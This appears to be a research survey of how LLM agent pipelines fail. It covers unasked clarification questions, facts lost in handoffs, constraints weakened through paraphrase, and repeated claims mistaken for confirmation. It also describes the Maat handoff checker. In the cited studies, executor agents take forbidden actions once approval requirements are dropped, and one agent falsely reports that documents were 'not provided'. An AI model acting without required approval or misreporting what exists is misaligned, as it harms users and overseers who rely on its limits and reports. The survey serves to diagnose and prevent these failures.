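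Forcing an early question doesn't necessarily help. In the study by Li and colleagues, nine models met 68.9% of the requirements on average with the original instructions and 44.1% when a simulated user rephrased those instructions. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting barely changed its score on rephrased requests (43.4% without the rule, 42.1% with it). One reason is that agents ask about the wrong things. Only 24% of the 609 questions in the main test concerned a requirement the user had left out.

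Many of the losses also had little to do with missing information. In 59.9% of the lower-scoring cases, the agent acted on the user's stated requirements but got at least one wrong. Only 17.1% involved unstated requirements alone. The 59.9% includes ordinary mistakes in carrying out the task, so it doesn't measure how often agents misread the goal.

### What a question costs

Every question takes some of the user's time, and some take more than others. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, define the cost of a question as

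1 + e + w,

where e is the effort of reading it and w is how avoidable it was. A judge model scores both, and each runs from 0 to 1. "Shall I move the review, or only check whether Thursday works?" might score 0.1 on both, for a cost of 1.2. A rambling message that asks when the review currently takes place, which the agent could look up, might score 0.5 and 0.9, for a cost of 2.4. Two annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, they found the one with the higher cost more tiring in 75% of their answers.

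Zhang and colleagues then limited how many questions eight models could ask in simulated customer service. With no limit, the models scored 49.4 out of 100 on average.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in cost to the user | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Limiting the agent to one question saves the user most of the effort but loses half the benefit of asking. The simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked, so questions were probably more valuable here than they would be with a customer who volunteers that information.

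Some models gain far more from each question than others do. On telecom tasks without a limit, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions per conversation and scored 31.9 points higher than when it couldn't ask. GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points.

Training can make agents better at asking for clarification. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask questions about coding tasks matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.80% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time.

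*Agentic Path Maps* adds that many users don't want to watch an agent work, so a question halfway through a run may go unanswered for hours. This is another reason to clarify the goal at the start, while the user is still there. Sometimes the agent can choose a reply that suits both readings of a request. "Thursday at three is free for everyone. Shall I move the review?" answers the user's question and delays the move only slightly if the user did want it.

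### Who is responsible for a wrong guess

Suppose a user who wants an agenda writes "Sort out the launch review for Thursday", and the agent moves the meeting instead. Researchers disagree about whether the agent made an error or the request was incomplete.

Mazaheri and Mazaheri treat acting on a misread goal as the agent's error. In their scheme, an agent should ask for clarification when going ahead without it would probably lead to a wrong or unsafe action, and the typical failure is "acting on an arbitrary interpretation". They also count asking about a request that is already clear enough as a failure.

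Barke and colleagues use separate categories for an agent that misinterprets the user's goal and one that can't complete the task because it lacks information at that point. This avoids blaming the agent for misreading something the user never wrote.

Whether a wrong guess counts as the agent's error or as a gap in the request can change the error count considerably, since a third of the failed retail runs that Barke and colleagues annotated fall into the category for missing information. Counting wrong guesses as the agent's errors may raise its error rate. A consistent count would then also have to include lucky guesses, because an agent that should have asked made the same poor decision even if it guessed right. The agent's rate falls if wrong guesses are attributed to the request instead, but someone then has to decide which requests were unclear. Vijayvargiya and colleagues treat a request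 as unclear if the missing information would prevent an expert from producing a successful solution. By a similar standard, a competent assistant would understand "Would Thursday at 3 work?" but would have to ask about "Sort out the launch review".

A call can be a locally well-formed error no matter who is to blame. The user wanted an agenda, so the call to `move_event` was wrong even if the request was poorly worded. The most useful record for a developer would show separately whether the request was unclear and whether the agent passed up a chance to ask. An agent that never had the chance needs a way to reach the user, while one that passed it up needs better judgement about when to ask.

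Some published counts don't show how often agents misread goals. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks by Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), has no category for this error. The closest is probably "wrong strategy", which covers 30% of the failures they could classify in one agent's runs. That category includes both breaking an explicit constraint and choosing an unsuitable method, so it can include failures by an agent that understood the goal perfectly.

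## Information lost when one agent hands work to another

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed run in which one agent operated a phone service and a supervisor agent held the user's login details. The phone agent's documentation required a particular username format, but the agent never told the supervisor, and the supervisor didn't ask. The logins kept failing, and the task failed as a result. The messages were ordinary text, so a schema check would have had nothing to reject.

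The writer of a handoff message has to choose what to keep before it knows what the receiver will need. In the launch-review example, the agent with the calendar might pass the job on like this:

```json
{
  "task": "Move the launch review and tell the attendees",
  "event_id": "EV-2041",
  "new_start": "2026-12-10T15:00",
  "notes": "All eight attendees are free."
}
```

The handoff message fills every field but omits the user's condition that the move happen only once the client agreed. (Keeping a condition but weakening its wording is a different error.) A required `conditions` field might remind the writer to look for one, but "none" would pass the check. The receiver can't detect the omission from the message alone either.

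The receiver can sometimes rediscover what the message left out. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), KC and Budathoki interrupt coding agents and have a successor finish the work. They define handoff debt as the extra effort an insufficient handoff causes, such as repeating tests and rereading files. According to Liu's *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), notes or a full trace reduced the successors' work but had less effect on how many tasks they solved. A coding agent can recover a lot by inspecting the project, but the calendar contains no record of the client's condition.

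Published counts probably miss much of this loss. Cemri and colleagues recorded failures in 1,642 traces from older models. Withheld information made up 0.85% of those failures, and failing to ask for clarification made up 6.8%. They count ignored messages and lost conversation history separately, although any of these four failures can leave an agent without the same fact.

### A chain of agents that pass notes

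Someone reading an ordinary trace can't easily tell whether an agent never knew something or knew it and failed to pass it on. Liu therefore built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, one button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the agent has set the dials correctly and made one further move. The agent has to discover these rules by experiment. Each attempt, or "life", earns up to five marks. The layout changes between lives, so only knowledge of the rules carries over.

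The rules of every world fit into 300 characters. The weakest of the six models reached the goal in 95.8% of lives when it had a note of that length from the designer, compared with 0.6% without a note. The main obstacle was therefore neither the space in a note nor the ability to use one.

Liu compared four ways of playing eight lives in a row. Each row of this table changes one thing from the row above.

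| Condition | Who plays each life | What the player receives | What the writer of the note can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | The same agent | Its full history | There is no note |
| Record relay | A new agent | The full record of earlier lives | There is no note |
| Compaction relay | A new agent | A 300-character note | The record of every life so far |
| Relay | A new agent | A 300-character note | The previous note and one life |

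In the relay, the usual kind of handoff, each summary builds on the last. The next table shows average scores over lives five to eight, and the score of an agent that plays a single life with no information.

| Model | No information | Relay | Memory | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% |
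| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% |

If S is the score with no information, R the relay score and M the memory score, the share lost is

(M − R) / (M − S).

Across the six models, 19% to 48% of what a model gained from its history was lost in the note. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share was 26% (0.64 / 2.45). For four of the six, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent on its fourth life.

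### Why the notes leave out the rules

The two intermediate conditions divide the loss into three parts. With F as the score for the record relay and C as the score for the compaction relay,

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

The first part is the loss from changing the agent, the second the loss from compressing the history once, and the third the loss from compressing it repeatedly. Liu ran all four conditions on the ten worlds where each of three models lost most.

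| Model | Changing the agent | One compression | Repeated compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 marks | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

A new agent with the full record did about as well as the agent that had played the earlier lives. For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Choosing the worlds with the largest losses probably exaggerates these figures, but over all 56 worlds, letting the writer read the full record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol had lost.

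According to Liu, an agent can discover some rules only by comparing what several agents have seen. Suppose a client turns down a nine o'clock meeting, and the agent leaves this out of its note because one refusal seems unimportant. The next agent sees the client turn down half past nine and leaves that out too. An agent that knew about both refusals might realise that the client avoids mornings, but no agent in the chain knows about both.

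The notes fit this account. When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule correctly, the next note also did so 89% of the time, but when a note lacked a rule, the next one supplied it only 14% of the time.

The loss was therefore largest in worlds that a model could learn only slowly. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks in worlds it solved within two lives when it had its full history, 0.62 in those that took three or four lives, and 1.01 in the rest. Weaker models lost little in the hardest worlds because they learned little there even with their full history. Stronger models learn more in those worlds, so they can lose more.

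Better instructions barely helped. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with ordinary notes, 1.98 when Liu told it to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when it had to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open. Instructions can't restore observations that earlier agents left out. Raising the note limit to 1,500 characters increased the score to 3.83, probably because longer notes had room for raw observations. When the writer had the full record, it scored 3.47 with only 300 characters.

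Liu recommends storing the raw record and writing every summary from it. The writer still has to read that record, which may be impractical after a very long run. The worlds are also small and artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that losses in real work would be the same size.

### When splitting a task still pays

Using a single agent avoids losing information in handoffs, but the agent's context grows as it works, and many models make more mistakes in long contexts. Anchan and Sen (2026) model this trade-off in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* with an agent that works through a ledger, one transaction per step. They chose the values below for illustration.

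| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Number of steps in the task | Varies |
| c₀ | Length of the task description | 1,000 tokens |
| k | Tokens that each step adds to the context | 400 |
| s | Length of a handoff summary | 300 tokens |
| g(c) | Loss at a step with c tokens in context, equal to −ln(1 − chance of failure) | 0.002 + 0.000005c |
| λ | Increase in g for each extra token | 0.000005 |
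| h | Handoff tax: the extra loss from starting with a summary, after allowing for the benefit of a shorter context | 0.02 |

Losses are logarithmic, so they add across steps. If every step has to succeed and steps fail independently, the chance of completing the task is e raised to minus the total loss. The attention tax at a step is the extra loss a single agent has because its context is longer than a fresh agent's. At step 22, the single agent has 9,800 tokens in context and fails about 5% of the time, while a fresh agent with a summary has 1,700 tokens and fails about 1%.

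Starting a new agent after every step beats using one agent when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk) = 2(0.02 + 0.0015) / 0.002 = 21.5,

so splitting the task this way pays from 22 steps. Handing off less often does better still, because each handoff then buys several steps with a short context. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h / λk), which is 4.5 here. With these values, the model gives the following chances of success:

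| Transactions | One agent | New agent every step | New agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |

In general, splitting a long task between agents helps when the accuracy a fresh agent gains from a shorter context, over all its steps, is greater than the accuracy lost in the handoff. If a model is just as accurate in a long context as in a short one, splitting never helps, because the shorter context doesn't make up for what the handoff loses.

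Anchan and Sen tested the model's predictions with gpt-oss-20b, a small open language model, on ledgers where some transactions referred to earlier ones. In single-agent runs, the failure rate per step rose from 2.7% below 2,000 tokens to 71% above 36,000. Handing the work to another agent every five steps raised the share of ledgers with the right final balance from 49% to 64% at 20 transactions, from 4% to 18% at 50 and from 0% to 10% at 100. The model had predicted that splitting the work would give better results at all three lengths. It also predicted that splitting would start to help at 10 transactions, but the researchers ran no ledgers that short.

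Handoffs were unusually easy in this task because the researchers told each agent to pass on the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions, which covered everything a later step could refer to. In Liu's worlds, nobody could give the agent writing the handoff such a list without revealing the rules. Handoffs could therefore do much more harm in an open-ended investigation, and splitting the work would then start to help later, if at all.

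### Two agents that each know half

Information can also go missing while both agents are still working and can ask each other questions. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving two copies of a model different halves of a puzzle and letting them talk. Across 32 puzzles and eleven models, the pairs scored 28% lower on average than a single agent with the whole puzzle. All eleven models are now well behind the best.

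To test how much of this gap came from the difficulty of combining two partial descriptions, the researchers also gave both halves to one agent. That lowered scores by only 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the type of puzzle. Dividing the halves between two agents lowered them by a further 0.10 to 0.27. Coordination therefore accounted for 80% to 86% of the gap.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers had a model describe 700 failed conversations, sorted the descriptions into themes and assigned each theme to a stage of the conversation. Adding up the themes gives these shares:

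| Stage | Typical problem | Share of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stating facts | An agent gave incomplete details, or counts that nobody had confirmed | 40% |
| Asking | An agent didn't ask its partner to confirm where the walls were | 12% |
| Combining both halves | An agent moved before the two had agreed on the layout | 33% |
| Rechecking | An agent confirmed a wrong path without working through it | 15% |

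These shares are rough because GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and many failures involved several problems. A judge model checked each failed conversation for all four problems and found at least two in 67% of them. In 13.9%, the only problem was that neither agent had asked the other for a specific fact. In one logic puzzle where each agent held six clues, the agents took turns announcing clues, never asked for one, and agreed on an answer with only one of its twelve entries right.

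Sun and colleagues told the agents to cite a source for each claim, ask a specific question early, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the answer before accepting it. These instructions closed about 38% of the gap (95% confidence interval roughly 24% to 52%), but only 18% when the instruction to ask a question was left out. Liu's instructions may have failed where these worked because each agent in Sun's study had a partner that still had the missing information and could supply it. The phone agent's supervisor also still had the missing information, so one question about the username might have been enough.

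### Fixed formats and shared files

Another remedy is to replace free-form summaries with documents in a fixed format and keep the details in shared files. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026), a system for engineering simulations, does this with three agents. The first writes a problem specification, the second turns it into a plan, and the third builds and runs the simulation. Each step of the plan states its objective, the operations and values it needs, and how to check the result. The agents pass on drawings and data files in their original form, so no agent has to summarise them. The third agent also saves every attempt to disk and can look up earlier ones.

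MarkovSim passed 16 of 18 runs on six standard problems. Lei and colleagues did not test a version without the fixed format, so the result doesn't show that the format helped. A stronger model, acting as a human engineer, also reviewed the work 134 times and corrected it 27 times. Some of those corrections may have compensated for details missing from the documents.

Eight faults got past MarkovSim's checks and entered the saved simulation. In two of them, the planner had filled in the required parts of each step but left out a detail that a later step needed. The third agent repaired both. Another fault was a mismatch of units between two steps that were each correct on their own. It surfaced only when the agent extracted the results, and the attempted repair ended the run.

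The other studies suggest that a fixed format works well for facts a developer knows every receiver will need, so a `username_format` field would probably have saved the phone agent's task. In Anchan and Sen's calibration runs, where the instructions said to pass on the balance, 299 of 300 notes carried it forward correctly. Liu's ledger had fixed headings, but it didn't help because the writers hadn't yet worked out what belonged under them.

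The receiver must have access to the source in case it needs information that nobody thought to pass on. In the launch-review example, the calendar agent could attach the user's original message, which is only a sentence long and includes the client's condition. A longer record would have to stay in a shared file, and the receiver might not open it if the note already looks complete.

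## Instructions and claims altered between agents

A handoff can mention the client's condition and still get it wrong. Suppose the request to move the launch review reaches the calendar agent through two handoffs:

| Message | Wording | Does the move have to wait? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | "once the client agrees" | Yes |
| First handoff | "client still to approve" | Unclear |
| Second handoff | "client approval expected" | Apparently not |

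Each version is a plausible paraphrase of the one before, but the calendar agent now moves the review without waiting to hear from the client. All three versions would pass a schema check and a search for the word "client".

A distortion, unlike an omission, keeps the content but changes its force, scope or certainty. The client's condition lost its force when it changed from a requirement to a forecast. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, give two examples of changed scope in coding agents. An instruction not to delete files outside one module becomes "clean up irrelevant files", and permission to inspect files becomes permission to edit a live system's settings. Certainty changes when "the client may agree" becomes "the client agreed".

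### How a requirement becomes a remark

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured how different kinds of rewriting weaken a constraint. Their tasks were invented office requests, such as sending a summary to a vendor when the required security approval is missing. Each run had three stages:

1. A reviewer model reads the full record and identifies what must happen before the action.
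2. A model writes a handoff.
3. An executor model chooses an action from the handoff, without seeing the full policy.

In the vendor example, the handoff message described the approval as "a formality". The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

The reviewer identified the constraint correctly in all 1,296 runs, so any later damage came from the handoff. In the control runs, the handoff included the full constraint. The other runs used the same tasks, models and permissions, but the writer applied one of five language operations. The table gives two versions of compression and one of each other operation. A constraint counts as deactivated if the handoff dropped or weakened it so that it no longer blocked the action.

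| Operation | Preserved | Deactivated | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Compression over several handoffs | 2.8% | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression that keeps set fields | 72.2% | 27.8% | 0% |
| Repeated agreement that the risk is low | 23.6% | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| A plan placed before the constraint | 33.3% | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Approval left to the next agent | 23.3% | 76.7% | 60.8% |
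| A similar past case cited as precedent | 61.7% | 38.3% | 24.2% |

These rates measure the effects of such rewriting, not how often agents do it unprompted. The forbidden-action rates also depend on the executor's instructions not to stop because of a caveat alone. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, while another model did so in 58.3% of its runs.

Sun and colleagues divide a constraint into four parts. The next table shows how often each part disappeared or weakened under three of the operations.

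| Part | In the launch-review example | Compression over several handoffs | Repeated agreement | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can lift the constraint | The client | 88.9% | 75.0% | 52.8% |
| That the action must wait | Don't move the review yet | 86.1% | 63.9% | 52.8% |
| What must happen first | The client agrees | 73.6% | 37.5% | 40.3% |
| What to do meanwhile | Ask the client | 54.2% | 38.9% | 34.7% |

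The first row is the least reliable. The automatic checker's answers matched those of a panel of five judge models only 65% of the time on who can lift the constraint, compared with 93% on whether the constraint still blocked the action.

The second row has the most effect on what the executor does. Executors given damaged handoffs with no repairs chose the forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Adding back what had to happen first reduced this to 73.4%, while adding back the statement that the action must wait reduced it to zero. An executor can have the information that an approval is missing and still go ahead if the handoff doesn't include the instruction to wait.

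Another remedy is to leave the handoff as it is and tell the executor to check authorisation before acting. On a fixed set of damaged handoffs, this cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and stricter instructions cut them to zero. But 95.3% of those handoffs still had a deactivated constraint, so a later agent without the same instruction could take a forbidden action.

### Requests with wrong details added

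An agent can also distort a request by trying to clarify it. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked models for facts such as the release years of books. In some runs, an orchestrator (an agent that divides up a task and assigns the parts) had to pass each question to an executor with web search. When the question was about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 as orchestrator asked the executor about the Lord Huron song of the same name. The executor correctly gave the song's release year, 2015, instead of the novel's. Fact-checking the executor's reply would not have caught the error, because the orchestrator had introduced it when it rewrote the question.

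Such additions are often useful when the model knows the book. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for books published after its training data ended. On those newer books, GPT-5 scored 91% when it did its own searches and 60% when it had to delegate, although altered questions account for only part of that gap. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but newer models also receive questions about things that appeared after their training. Passing on the user's exact words with the rewritten question would at least let the executor notice a mismatch.

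### Agents that serve different people

The chance of distortion may be greater when each agent has its own private files and works for someone else. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a study led by Salesforce, examined more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios in which agents represent different people or organisations. The researchers identified 20 kinds of failure, three of which concern altered instructions and claims:

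- **Scope distortion.** An agent drops, narrows or broadens a limit when it delegates work or files a result. The limits include price ceilings, renewal caps and the need for approval. For example, "renew the contract if the price rises by no more than 7%" might become "renew the contract".
- **False statements that a document is missing.** An agent reports that a document was "not provided" when another agent has it. In one legal task, the lead agent listed an expert report and a sales spreadsheet as not provided. Two colleagues in its directory held them, but it had contacted neither. "I don't have it" had become a claim about what existed, and the deliverable still scored 0.75 out of 1.
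- **Records that disagree.** Two agents file different accounts of something on which they should agree. In a simulated security incident, an analyst found that the compromised machine was `vpn-gw-2`, but the lead had isolated `vpn-gw-1`. The analyst objected and named the right machine in its written account, yet entered the wrong one in the field for the isolated machine.

Agents sometimes prevented the third failure themselves. In one contract negotiation, the buyer's agent sent the seller's agent the terms it was about to file so that their copies would match line by line.

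In the study, no agent fetched a source again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim. Agents repeated calculations and objected when a claim contradicted evidence they already had, as the security analyst did. In one run, an agent whose built-in web tool had failed told a colleague that it had no web access, although it could have reached the web with a shell command. The team never found the answer. Agents did make comparisons when the task's rules required them. One release agent tested a rebuilt model against the original, rejected it, and approved it only after later rounds matched exactly.

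Stojanovska and colleagues found that orchestrators did some weaker checking. The orchestrators questioned or rejected about 3% of executors' answers and sent 7% to 9% of tasks out again. Much of this repetition was unnecessary, since they also repeated 6% to 9% of tasks that an executor had already answered correctly.

Shekkizhar and colleagues present their scenarios as a diagnostic tool and make no claim about how common each failure is. Much of the search for failures relied on automatic tagging, which may have missed some. The scenarios also differ from ordinary pipelines, where all the agents usually serve one user and can often open the same files. Some agents, such as the lead in the security incident, had private instructions to cover something up. But 374 of the 488 scenarios were cooperative, and the false "not provided" claim came from one of the cooperative ones. An ordinary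 pipeline can fail in the same way whenever an agent relies on another agent's report without opening the source.

### How one claim comes to look like several

An unchecked claim becomes more convincing as more agents repeat it. Suppose one agent writes "client approval expected", and two others read this note and each write "the client has approved". A calendar agent deciding whether to move an event now has three messages that seem to support the move, but the second and third are based only on the first.

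Three independent reports can be much stronger evidence than three copies of one report. Suppose the probability that a client has approved is 50%, and a report of approval is three times as likely if the client has approved as if the client hasn't. One report raises the probability of approval to 75%. With n independent reports the odds are 3ⁿ to 1, so three raise the probability to 27/28, or about 96%, while three copies of one report leave it at 75%.

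Models often treat copies of a claim as extra evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested models with false claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted the claims 33% of the time after one report and 96% after three identical ones. Gemini Pro's acceptance rate rose from 11% to 59%, and to 100% when the three reports used different wording. The last result matters for pipelines because agents usually paraphrase one another.

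*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models notice that several sources share an origin. In one scenario, five web pages give 1204 as the founding date of an invented town, and all of them trace back to an anonymous forum post whose author was guessing. Across 100 such scenarios, seven of twelve models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases, and the other five in at most 5%.

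Some of those five were reacting to the weak wording of the original post. When the researchers made every page equally neutral and changed only which page cited which, only three of the twelve models responded strongly to the difference. GPT-5.5 called the claim established in 4 of 100 cases when the pages shared one origin and in 93 of 100 when they had two independent origins. GPT-4o called it established every time under both conditions.

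A model can also recognise that a source is weak but fail to pass that judgement on. In 100 scenarios with a weak source, Jiao and colleagues had four older models summarise the pages and answer from the summary alone.

| Model | Recognised the weak origin when asked | Called the claim established, from its summary | The same, with its own label attached | The same, with a label from Claude Opus |
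|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o identified the evidence as weak in 97 cases, but its prose summaries rarely made this clear enough. Adding a short label fixed most of the problem. The models that read the labels accepted all the well-supported claims that Opus had labelled correctly, so the labels didn't just make the models more cautious. But the models followed wrong labels almost as consistently, accepting 159 of 164 weak claims that a poor labeller had marked as independent.

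The label has to record where a claim came from. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a rule for this. If R(u) and R(v) are the sets of original sources behind two records, the records count as independent only when both sets are non-empty and

R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅.

This rule counts the three messages about the client as one source. It is cautious, because two records that share a source fail the test even if each also has its own evidence.

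A tool call can similarly omit how confident the agent was. An agent that slightly prefers Chen's review (EV-2041) to Novak's (EV-2047) writes "EV-2041", as it would if it were certain. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the next agent sees the choice but not how close it was. Adding "55% confident" would help, though according to *LProp* (2026) a score alone doesn't convey the alternatives. Writing "EV-2041, but possibly EV-2047" gives the next agent a specific alternative to check.

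Passing a claim between agents doesn't always make it less accurate. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), by Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, reports that in three-agent chains, a measure of factual inconsistency fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last.

### Checking handoffs against the original request

Ordinary code can compare each handoff with the original request before the next agent reads it. For the launch review, a developer might store three rules:

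| Rule | In the second handoff | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The event is EV-2041 | EV-2041 | Accepted |
| The new start is 15:00 on 10 December | 15:00 on 10 December | Accepted |
| The client's reply is on record before the move | No reply | Blocked |

The third rule needs a separate field, such as the ID of the client's email, because code can't reliably determine whether "client approval expected" means the client has approved.

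*Maat* (Elina, 2026) tests a system of the same name that compares handoffs between agents with an "anchor", a stored record of what the workflow may do, including its limits, approved names and required fields. The check uses no language model, so the same handoff, rules and settings always produce the same verdict. In a simulated insurance claim, Maat stopped a payout of €1,310 where the contract allowed €810. In a shop simulation, it detected that one product had three different prices on three marketplaces.

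The evaluation used six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5. Elina planted errors in the data and ran each workflow without Maat, with warnings only, and with Maat able to halt the run. Maat halted 94 of the 174 runs in which it had that power. Elina then read every halt:

- 45 stopped the planted error.
- 13 stopped a real error that nobody had planted, such as a total that didn't match its line items.
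- One was a justified request for help.
- 35 were false alarms on correct work.

Most of the false alarms (22) occurred because state left over from earlier runs switched Maat to its strictest setting. In that setting, Maat required a source for every value but missed sources that the agents had supplied. Eight others occurred because Maat treated a valid empty answer, such as "no allergies", as missing information. In the hospital workflow, 17 of 22 halts were false alarms.

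The first version of the paper reported gains in all six workflows, partly because the scoring for three of them counted any early halt as a success. After leaving out runs with unjustified halts, Elina found gains of 7.7% to 29.1% in five workflows and almost no change in the sixth. Those figures overstate Maat's benefit, since unjustified halts also stop useful work. When Elina scored them as failures, four of the six workflows did worse with Maat than without it. Elina has since corrected the faults and tested the corrections on saved outputs, but has not reported new live runs. The paper comes from the company that developed Maat, which keeps the engine's workings private.

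Maat also misses any false statement that breaks none of its rules. It works better for amounts, identities and limits than for changes of wording, so "must" could become "should" in a free-text note undetected. A developer could catch some of these changes by requiring a field that states whether the action must wait, which Sun and colleagues found to be the most important field, and comparing that field with the stored original at every handoff.

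For the launch review, code can also use the email's identifier to confirm that the email exists, came from the client and arrived after the request. If the email reads "Thursday probably works", someone still has to decide whether the client has agreed.

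## How common each class is

A percentage for agent errors can be a share of several different things. Suppose a calendar agent handles 1,000 requests in a month and fails 200 of them. Its traces contain 500 errors of all types, and in 30 runs the error is that it moved the wrong meeting. The agent notices and reverses ten of those moves, and the other 20 runs fail. A tester then gives it 100 requests that each match two meetings, and it moves the wrong one 26 times. These invented figures give four error rates for the same agent:

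| Wrong-meeting errors as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| All errors | 30 of 500 | 6% |
| All runs | 30 of 1,000 | 3% |
| Tasks built to provoke the error | 26 of 100 | 26% |

The 3% figure measures how often the agent moves the wrong meeting. The 10% figure may be more useful to a developer choosing which failure to fix next. The 26% figure shows that the agent handles ambiguous requests badly, but not how often such requests arrive. The 26.0% wrong-entity rate that Suresh Babu and Indukuri measured has the same limitation.

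Suppose an agent fails 200 of 1,000 runs, 20 of them because of a wrong move, and makes ten more wrong moves that it reverses. Wrong moves cause 10% of the failed runs, and multiplying that by the 20% failure rate gives 2% of all runs. This figure leaves out the ten moves the agent reversed. An error's share of failed runs can also rise while the agent improves. If a developer prevents 100 of the other failures, the same 20 wrong moves account for 20% of failed runs.

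Some datasets can't show how often each type of error occurs naturally. *Diagnosing with Insights*, for example, built its dataset by inserting a chosen number of errors of each type into successful runs.

### The errors that decided failed runs

Barke and colleagues provide the most useful count by failed run. They labelled 170 failed runs from four sources: a simulated shop; Flash, a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services; Magentic-One, a general web and file assistant; and a mixture of coding, maths and other tasks from two earlier datasets.

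The annotators first marked every step at which an agent failed to make progress. They then picked the critical failure, meaning the first error from which the agent did not recover, and gave it one of nine labels. Three annotators labelled 30 of the runs independently, and their agreement averaged 0.89 on Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means that annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. The annotators applied the labels very consistently, at least on those 30 runs.

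| Critical failure | Shop (39 runs) | Cloud faults (42) | Web and files (44) | Mixed tasks (45) | Runs, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread tool output | 20.5% | 33.3% | 34.1% | 33.3% | 52 |
| Departure from instructions or plan | 20.5% | 23.8% | 18.2% | 33.3% | 41 |
| Underspecified request | 33.3% | 19% | 0% | 0% | 21 |
| Invented or omitted information | 2.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 17.8% | 17 |
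| Misread intent | 15.4% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.7% | 13 |
| Blocked access | 0% | 0% | 20.5% | 2.2% | 10 |
| System fault | 2.6% | 14.3% | 2.3% | 0% | 8 |
| No tool for the request | 5.1% | 0% | 6.8% | 2.2% | 6 |
| Invalid call | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 1 |

The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages. They total 169 instead of 170 because the percentages for the mixed tasks account for only 44 of the 45 runs.

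Misread tool output was the deciding error in 31% of these runs, and departures from instructions or the plan were the deciding error in 24%. With samples this small, the order of the two could easily be due to chance. The ranking also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Underspecified requests were the deciding error in a third of the failed shop runs but in none of the 89 runs on web, file and mixed tasks, so they would have ranked much higher in a dataset with more shop runs.

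Invalid calls, blocked access and system faults add up to 19 announced failures, or 11% of the 169 runs. The share ranges from 3% in the shop to 23% on web and file tasks. In nine of the 19, something blocked Magentic-One's access. Of the other 150 runs, 21 had a request that lacked information and six had an agent with no suitable tool. Leaving those out gives a rough count of 123 locally well-formed errors, or 73%. The count is rough because the labels describe why a run failed, not which checks the deciding message passed.

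Agents may write invalid calls more often than the single invalid call suggests, because an invalid call usually produces an error message that gives the agent a chance to recover, and an error is not critical if the agent recovers from it. Only 44 (15%) of the 295 failures that annotators marked in the 44 long web and file runs were critical.

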